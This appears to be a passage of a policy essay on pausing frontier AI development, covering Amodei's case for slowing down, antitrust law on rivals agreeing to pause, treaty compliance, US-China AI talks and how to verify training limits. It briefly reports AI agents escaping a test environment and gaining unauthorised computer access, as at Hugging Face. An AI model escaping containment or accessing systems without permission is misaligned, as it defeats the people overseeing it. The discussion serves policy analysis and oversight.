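Amodei objects to a full pause partly because of what people would lose by waiting. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths.

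A catastrophe would also deprive people of the AI benefits that a pause would delay. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, a one-year pause would lose one year of them, and a catastrophe would destroy all 50. The pause is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1/50, or two percentage points. Counting the deaths that a catastrophe would cause, or the benefits after 50 years, lowers that threshold. But nobody can measure how much a pause would reduce the risk, and it might not reduce it at all if researchers wasted the time.

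Amodei thinks researchers would have wasted a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach them much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore prefers slowing development to halting it, so that researchers can study current models in the meantime. His argument also gives the drafter a reason to specify what each company will do with the extra time.

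Il Foglio questions the need for a global agreement on the pace of AI development to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment. It recommends certified containment, fast incident reporting and liability for negligent releases. Companies should adopt such measures whether or not they pause. The measures would address the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, but Amodei also worries that AI will improve faster than anyone can identify new failures.

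Some critics doubt that the companies want to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". If Anthropic signed and published an assurance contract, rivals could sign it too and see whether Anthropic stopped, instead of guessing at Amodei's motives.

A conditional pause would work only if the rivals preferred a joint pause to winning. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the result depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In some cases both players pause readily, and in others both race whatever they are offered. A conditional pause is most useful when both would rather pause but each fears that the other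 will exploit its pause.

In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the second player speeds up to overtake it. The model implies that the second player stops speeding up when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, rather than when it runs short of chips. A leading developer that wants rivals to join a pause should therefore show them what went wrong in its own tests.

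## When competition law forbids rivals to agree

In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a league as a group of people connected by covenants. He considers leagues between countries lawful and useful while they last, because countries have no power above them to protect them. But subjects of the same government can get what they are owed from their sovereign, so he thinks leagues among them are mostly unnecessary and "savour of unlawful design". He considers such a league unlawful if its purpose is evil or unknown to the government.

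Hobbes is also wary of merchants who combine with official permission. He writes that when a government lets traders form a single company for all trade with a foreign country, they become the only buyers of exports and the only sellers of imports at home, and can set both prices.

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, rests on a similar suspicion. Hobbes assumes that the sovereign already gives people the protection they would seek from a league, but no American law makes an AI developer's rivals slow down. A developer that will pause only if its rivals do therefore needs an agreement with them, and that agreement may be illegal.

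### Why a joint pause may break American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They usually follow the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But some kinds of agreement, such as agreements to fix prices, share out customers or limit output, are harmful so often that courts treat them as illegal per se, condemning them without hearing the companies' reasons.

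Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like a limit on output. Companies that normally compete would be agreeing not to develop or release products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat such limits as illegal per se. It made an exception for limits on televised college football, because teams cannot offer a sport without agreeing on some rules, but it still found those limits illegal under the rule of reason. AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so they would struggle to get the same exception.

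Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that pauses on its own does not break it, and Anthropic's delay to its next training run raises little concern. Inviting rivals to follow is slightly riskier. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. It had accused the company of using a public call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. An open offer to pause for safety is very different, but a cautious company lawyer would notice that both are public invitations to rivals.

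Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as a written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties, would also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Courts also normally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that cheated might argue that the pause was unlawful and ask for its deposit back.

Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies that agreed. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 5% chance that a court will rule a pause illegal and find that it cost customers $2 billion. The damages would be $6 billion, so the expected cost is $300 million before legal fees. The developer could have to pay all the damages itself, while everyone would share any gain in safety. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court can deter companies even from agreements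 that judges would eventually approve.

### Whether safety is a defence

Developers would reply that they had agreed to pause in order to protect the public. American engineers tried a similar defence in the 1970s. Their professional society banned competitive bidding as unethical, so an engineer could not discuss his price until a client had chosen him. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger people.

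In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence. The trial judge had not decided whether the danger was real, because he thought it made no difference. The Court held that judges applying the rule of reason must consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and cannot accept the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. It called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

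A joint pause could therefore fail even if a court agreed to hear the companies' reasons. Developers that test models together can argue that customers get better products, a benefit competition law recognises. The benefit of a pause is that dangerous models arrive later, and the companies achieve that by competing less.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a bridge collapse also mostly hurts people who did not hire the engineer, and the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for large projects that affect public safety. Developers would have a better argument in the scale of the harm, since a judge who believed that a model could kill millions of people would have a strong reason to distinguish the engineers' case. Even so, few companies would risk billions of dollars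 on a judge accepting that argument.

The engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, whether or not the client was experienced, but the Supreme Court said the society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. By analogy, developers could more easily defend a pause that begins when a model fails a specific test than a general agreement to slow down.

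European law is more open to such arguments. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans and voids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission can fine each company involved up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But the article exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts companies no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

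The Commission used this exemption in 1999 to let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. In 2021, however, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause in AI development would partly raise a standard, as the washing machine agreement did, and partly hold back improvement, as the carmakers' agreement did.

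### From safer to riskier agreements

Courts do not appear to have ruled on any safety agreement between frontier developers. The order below runs from lowest to highest antitrust risk, as suggested by the kinds of cooperation listed in Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, and by the distinctions in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

1. Sharing incident reports. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Reports about AI incidents should be similar if they leave out prices, costs, customers and business plans. A group can still get into trouble by keeping what it shares from outsiders. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure, got exclusive access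 to a powerful model, and aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, recounts an argument that this could break Section 1.

2. Common test standards. If companies agree only on how to measure a danger, each can decide for itself what to do about the result. The main risk is that the largest companies will design tests that smaller rivals cannot afford to run.

3. Joint audits. Assessors who look inside several companies may learn when each plans to release its next model, and could pass this on. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. An independent auditor that reports to each company separately would reduce the risk.

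4. A common release threshold. Companies that promise not to release a model until it passes a test are jointly deciding what reaches the market. As aicentral notes, a company that helps set the threshold gains some influence over whether and when a rival's model can clear it.

5. A joint limit on training. This is the closest to a plain limit on output, and it would include an agreement among four companies not to start large training runs for six weeks. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to artificial general intelligence, and to assist it instead, could raise the same problem once the rival accepted.

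Felstead describes a less risky version of a joint limit, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells companies when to pause. This is easier to defend because the developers promise nothing directly to one another. But a failed test at one company would still stop work at another, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement among the developers.

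Wording also affects the risk. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise more favorably, but it would do little to reassure a developer afraid of pausing alone. The White House Accord has the same strength and weakness, because its signatories promised to have controls and auditors but did not limit what any of them could build.

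### Ways to make an agreement lawful

A company can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC offers advisory opinions. These are the quickest remedies because they need no new law, but they offer limited protection. A letter covers only one agency's intentions. According to Mondaq, a judge in a private lawsuit or a case brought by a state may find the letter persuasive but is not bound by it.

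General guidance would help companies that have not yet settled on a plan. The two agencies used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" where they were unlikely to object. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. One research group suggested a safety zone for joint research below a market share of 25%. If the limit applied to the partners' combined share, the leading AI developers would probably exceed it.

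The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture pay only actual damages instead of triple. Felstead thinks a well-drafted agreement on safety research could qualify. But the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow limits tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, as long as they are temporary, public and open to review.

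Congress extended the Act in 2004 to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might therefore have more protection than its founders.

A specific exemption would give companies the most certainty. One model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of cyber threat information for security purposes from antitrust law. Congress gave that Act an expiry date, and it lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. If developers relied on a similar exemption for a long pause, their agreement could become illegal partway through.

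The last method is a government order that leaves the companies nothing to agree on. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, Felstead writes, a company that obeyed would plainly not be conspiring. Approval from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known of their programme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme. President Trump's signature on the Accord would not legalise a pause either.

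American courts, however, protect joint lobbying by rivals, even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition. So even if competition law forbids developers to promise one another to pause, they can still jointly ask Congress to require them all to pause, which is roughly how people create a sovereign in Hobbes's account.

### What companies asked for in 2026

Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The request seems to have broadened since. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

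Not all the companies thought they needed a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver just to talk.

Anthropic had not turned Amodei's idea into legal text either. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, as saying that Anthropic was still working on "if or how" to put the proposals on pacing into policy language. The bill it did draft relied on court orders instead. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. A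 company that obeyed the judge would need no antitrust exemption. But such an order would stop only one model at a time, and only when disaster was close, so it could not replace an agreement to slow the industry.

Officials gave the companies little encouragement. Ferguson said that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", though he added that this was his personal opinion and that the President would set policy. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

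Some senators were more willing to help. They had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Other lawmakers worried a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

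Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that companies keep training extremely expensive new models partly because they fear that a rival will overtake them. If they all agreed to slow down, they could spend less without that fear.

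The magazine compares Amodei's plan to the National Recovery Administration, through which the American government let industries form cartels during the Depression. It also says railway companies lobbied for a rule requiring every railway to publish its rates, which made it easy to catch cartel members who secretly offered discounts. It suspects that embedded evaluators would serve the same purpose.

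A cartel and a safety agreement both need a way to detect cheating, so a government cannot tell them apart by their inspections alone. But a cartel raises its members' profits by making customers pay more or accept less, and whoever drafts an exemption from competition law can make that harder. The exemption could cover only named tests and training limits, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and end on a fixed date. The companies could also publish the whole agreement, which would answer Hobbes's complaint about leagues whose purpose the government does not know.

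Some critics say the companies do not need an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* summarizes Hanley and Rao (2026) as calling the request for one "a ruse" and saying that safety talks can be structured in the meantime. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

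The critics are probably right about sharing incident reports or agreeing on tests, and Lehane's account supports them, but they have not shown that rivals could lawfully agree to limit training. Kanter also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That is true of a flaw that a company can fix by itself, but it does not help a developer that believes the race is dangerous and expects to be overtaken if it stops. Such a developer cannot rely on talk alone either. The volunteers in Ostrom's experiments did well because they agreed on how much each would take, and competition law forbids companies from having that kind of conversation.

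For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted a special exemption from Congress, and the most common view was that existing law, with guidance from the agencies, would be enough. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition.

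By early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published guidance on a joint pause or a review letter approving one, and no exemption appears to have become law. The defence bill was still unfinished at the start of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to use it for restrictions on chip exports to China. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Companies could obey those rules without agreeing on anything with each other, but the rules would not make any of them slow down.

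## Why states keep agreements that nobody can enforce

No American law can bind developers in China, so a limit on both countries' developers would need an agreement between their governments. No court could make either government keep it. Hobbes nevertheless wrote in chapter 22 of *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions) that leagues between states are "profitable for the time they last".

Hobbes held that a league with no power over its members stays valid until one of them has a just cause for distrust. This supports the narrow reading of his rule about covenants, because a league that was void from the start could not last at all.

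In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes suggests why states manage without a sovereign better than people do. Rulers are always ready for war, he says, but they keep their subjects at work, so this does not produce the misery of the state of nature. A state can usually survive being cheated and remember who did it. That may not hold for advanced AI if cheating could give one country a lead from which its rival never recovered.

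### Why breaches are rare

The American lawyer Louis Henkin observed in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that almost all states keep almost all their international obligations almost all the time. Scholars have explained this in several ways, which lead to different advice for treaty drafters.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments seldom set out to cheat. They negotiate for years and sign only what suits them, and then their officials follow the rules out of routine. Most breaches happen because the text is unclear, because a government lacks the money or skilled staff to comply, or because the required changes take longer than anyone expected. Their remedy was to settle disputes about meaning, help governments that are struggling, and question governments in public about their compliance. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were expensive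 and rarely worth the effort.

Robert Keohane assumed in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states act in their own interest. He argued that treaties and international bodies make it easier for states to see what others are doing, so each has more to lose by cheating. Andrew Guzman divided that loss into three parts in *How International Law Works* (2008). Under reciprocity, the victim stops keeping its own side of the agreement. Under retaliation, the victim punishes the offender in a way that also hurts itself, for instance by imposing tariffs. The offender also damages its reputation, so other states demand more before they sign agreements with it.

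A government that reciprocated a rival's cheating by resuming training would punish the rival but also add to the shared danger that led it to sign. It would probably resume anyway, to avoid falling behind.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett studied which treaties can enforce themselves. In such a treaty, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Suppose that each country that cuts its pollution spends 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. No country would act alone. If three countries act together, each gets 12 for the 10 it spends. If one left, the other two would get only 8 each and would stop, so the country that left would lose its net gain of 2. A fourth member could leave and still get 12 without spending anything, because the other three would continue. The treaty therefore stops at three members, even though a hundred countries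 would gain 390 each if they all took part.

If the benefit rises to 6, two members are enough to sustain the treaty, and a third would leave. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties tend to attract few members when there is most to gain from cooperation. That finding is less discouraging for AI, because most frontier developers are in two countries. If only the United States and China matter, neither can quit and rely on the other to keep to the treaty alone. But the model assumes that everyone can see who has quit.

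### The objection that states sign only what suits them

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties. But in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), they argued that we can learn little from this, because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they otherwise would. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, so the stronger the penalties have to be.

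Suppose two countries each accept a restraint of depth a. Each gains 4a from the other's restraint and loses a² from its own, so the agreement is worth 4a − a² to each of them. A country that secretly cheats avoids the loss of a².

| Depth (a) | Worth of the agreement to each | Saving from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

A depth of 2 is best for both countries. Compared with a depth of 1, it raises the value of the agreement by a third but makes cheating four times as tempting. At a depth of 0.1 both countries would probably comply without any penalty, but that would not show that penalties are unnecessary at a depth of 2.

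Chayes and Chayes could reply that shallow treaties often become deeper once the members are used to working together. Some have, but the members may have deepened only the treaties where cheating had turned out to be unattractive.

### A test with exchange controls

Researchers have tried to settle the question by studying Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It forbids members to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, or to run several exchange rates at once, unless the IMF approves. Members could put off accepting these rules indefinitely, and many waited for decades, so researchers can compare governments that had accepted them with those that had not.

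*International Law and State Behavior* (2000), by Beth Simmons, used data on more than 100 countries between 1967 and 1997 to estimate first what led governments to accept Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement, and then how likely each country was to restrict payments in a given year. After allowing for economic conditions, Simmons found that countries that had accepted the article were significantly less likely to impose restrictions. They also complied more reliably when other countries in their region did. Simmons thought that governments kept the commitment to protect their reputation with investors and trading partners.

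Jana von Stein reanalysed the data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), concerned that the countries that sign a treaty might be those that would have complied anyway. Suppose that 10% of countries with secure supplies of foreign currency restrict payments, and 50% of countries with insecure supplies do, whether or not they sign. If the secure countries sign and the insecure ones don't, non-signatories will restrict payments five times as often as signatories, even though the treaty has had no effect.

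Simmons had allowed for the differences she could measure, but governments may also differ in ways that no data set records, such as how determined they are to keep their markets open. Von Stein therefore estimated signing and compliance together. If countries that are more likely to sign than their measured traits predict are also less likely to restrict payments than those traits predict, an unmeasured cause probably explains both. She found strong signs of such a cause, and once she allowed for it, the commitment itself had little effect. She also pointed out that IMF staff had discouraged countries from accepting Article VIII before they were ready, so acceptance was partly a certificate of good behaviour.

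Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared signatories with non-signatories that closely resembled them, most of the effect remained. But this kind of matching can't remove unmeasured differences, which were von Stein's concern.

Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren partly addressed this problem in 2009 by looking at countries whose governments had moved to the left since accepting Article VIII and might therefore have been more willing to control payments. The commitment still seemed to restrain these governments, although they had not chosen it. Article VIII probably did change what some governments did, though by less than the raw comparison suggests.

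The result may not carry over to AI. The IMF reviews its members' exchange restrictions and publishes a list of them every year, so a breach is hard to hide. A government that restricts payments also angers investors immediately.

### Ozone and germ weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main group, and members later agreed to stop using them. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Barrett gave this rule much of the credit for the treaty's success, because once enough countries had joined, those outside would lose their markets. The threat to cut off trade was also credible, since members did not want factories to move to countries outside the treaty and sell the banned chemicals back to them.

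The treaty also rewarded poorer countries for joining. They got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. When Russia said it could not meet its 1996 deadline, the other members negotiated a new schedule and foreign donors helped to close its factories, much as Chayes and Chayes would have advised. Every country has now joined.

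Downs and his colleagues could fairly say that the treaty was easier to keep than it looks. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes.

Other countries can also detect breaches of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were falling more slowly than they should. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the extra gas to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and the emissions soon fell.

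The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect for violations. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The Soviet government had helped to negotiate the treaty, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

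Unclear wording or a lack of skilled staff cannot explain this breach. The Soviet Union found the promise burdensome and broke it. The United States kept it, but this required little further change because it had already given up its germ weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing too. Inspections could have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

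The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in a 1987 treaty that banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years, until inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile starting in 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. The treaty had served both countries' interests for about three decades.

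### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have been trying to talk about AI since 2023. When they met in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates treated the American fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in such talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

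Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September 2026. Later that month, when President Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China said in its statement that it would take place in November.

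The US and Chinese delegations had set the next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of the meeting appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so either government could claim that an exchange had taken place.

The channel is not ready to use, as far as outsiders can tell. The governments have not said who will staff it or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two must then agree on how bad an incident has to be before one warns the other.

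Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Something much like that happened at Hugging Face, and California's law did not require it to be reported. A hotline between governments would be of little use if companies did not have to tell their own government what had gone wrong.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments still have to decide which operations count and how much human involvement is enough. Chayes and Chayes would expect breaches of a promise this vague even if both sides meant to keep it.

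WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details. So far the two governments have mostly promised to talk and to warn each other, which both have reason to do anyway. If they use the channel faithfully for five years, they will learn how to handle AI incidents together, but that record will be weak evidence that they could keep a limit on training.

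Others want a much deeper agreement. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Two months later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it soon, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs. Neither proposal appears close to success. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

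### How inspectors could check a limit on training

A treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI rather than large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule, so it examines ways to show that chips are not being used for large runs. Inspectors would first rule out computers that could not support a large run, then check the rest.

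This would spare most computer owners, as a rough calculation shows. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 H100s would take about 79 years to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations. To reach it in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips, which would use roughly 400 megawatts of electricity. Newer chips would reduce both figures, but the site would still be hard to hide.

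Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have the harder task of learning what its chips are doing without learning the developer's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, some on the chips, some on equipment outside them and some that rely on people. The table shows several of these checks and the main difficulty with each.

| Method | What it could show | Main difficulty |
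|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Training looks much like other work |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether thousands of chips are working on one job | Inspectors might see trade secrets |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the operator described it honestly | Cannot reveal undeclared work |
| Power sensors | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Gives only rough estimates |
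| Certificates signed by the chip | Which program ran | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and orders | Employees may fear their own government |

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating part of it. During training, the operator would record a digital fingerprint of the code, the data and the state of the model at regular intervals. Altering any of these later would change the fingerprint. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun them on a machine both sides trust, and check that the results match. If the operator had lied about 5% of the intervals and the inspectors checked 60, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

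An operator could instead leave a whole job out of its records. To detect this, inspectors would need a reliable count of the chips and sensors that could show the chips had done more computing than the records implied. The methods therefore work best together. People inside the companies, such as embedded evaluators, could help find what the instruments missed.

Much of the equipment does not yet exist in a form that is secure against a hostile government. Someone has to build cable taps that reveal the pattern of traffic but not its content, a secure place for the repeated work, and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with a chip. Experts from both countries would need to try to break all of it before either country relied on it.

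Even a perfect system would miss some breaches. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at one-eighth of the limit could, after two years, match one that the limit had originally forbidden. The members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more small computers under the agreement.

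Smuggling makes it harder to count chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven months. Smugglers probably scatter the chips among many buyers, but an inspector would have to confirm that.

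### How a treaty could give developers a sovereign

A treaty between governments could make AI developers keep their promises without a world government. Each government would write the agreed limit into law and punish its own companies for breaking it. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires every member to make the banned activities a crime. A developer in California would no longer have to trust one in Beijing to keep its word, but it would have to believe that the Beijing developer feared punishment by the Chinese government as much as it feared punishment by the US government.

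The treaty would also give each government a reason to pass the law. American officials have resisted binding rules partly because they expect Chinese companies to ignore them. That objection would be much weaker if China accepted the same limit and allowed inspections. Competition law would not be an obstacle either.

There would still be no sovereign above the governments, so the treaty would have to rest on inspections, each side's readiness to resume training if the other cheated, and whatever else either side could withhold. A law that bound companies also would not stop work in secret government laboratories, like the ones where the Soviet Union built its germ weapons.

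Reciprocity works only if a country learns of a violation in time to respond. If one country starts a secret 100-day training run and inspectors discover it after 30 days, the other country can start its own run a month behind. If they discover it only when the model is finished, the other country is more than three months behind, and its rival may already be using the new model to build the next. Annual visits would be close to useless, so inspectors need to watch the chips continuously.

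The United States can't use export controls on chips to threaten China, as the Montreal Protocol used its trade rule, because it already applies them to China. It could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, though that offer is losing value as China makes more of its own chips. TechRadar reports that, according to Bessent, China has ordered few of the H200 processors that the United States allows Nvidia to sell there.

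China's own chips would also complicate inspections. DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips to train its next models, and Alibaba is using chips it designed itself, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). A monitoring feature in Nvidia's chips would therefore miss some of China's leading models. China has reason to distrust such a feature anyway. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips made for the Chinese market contained a back door.

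### Why each government might still doubt the other

Chinese officials may think the United States would use a treaty to preserve its lead. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that they see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They have some grounds for suspicion. A freeze on training would keep American companies ahead for as long as it lasted. A News also reports that within weeks of the September summit, the United States introduced new controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

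American officials, for their part, may doubt that China would enforce a limit on its own developers if its government tolerates chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. That belief would give China less reason to accept a limit now.

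Each government must also consider how long the other's promise will last. A new American president can withdraw from most agreements, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he took office. Outsiders can't sue the Chinese government or read much about its decisions in a free press, so they would have fewer chances to learn of a breach from sources inside the country.

By Hobbes's test, most of these suspicions do not excuse a breach, because both governments already have them and would be signing anyway. A treaty could list the new events that would release a member, such as the discovery of an undeclared data centre or an inspector being turned away, and let a smaller breach suspend only part of the agreement. The two governments could also proceed in stages, starting with a joint test of monitoring equipment on a few hundred chips in each country. Neither would have to slow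 down for the test, and both would learn whether the equipment works before relying on it.
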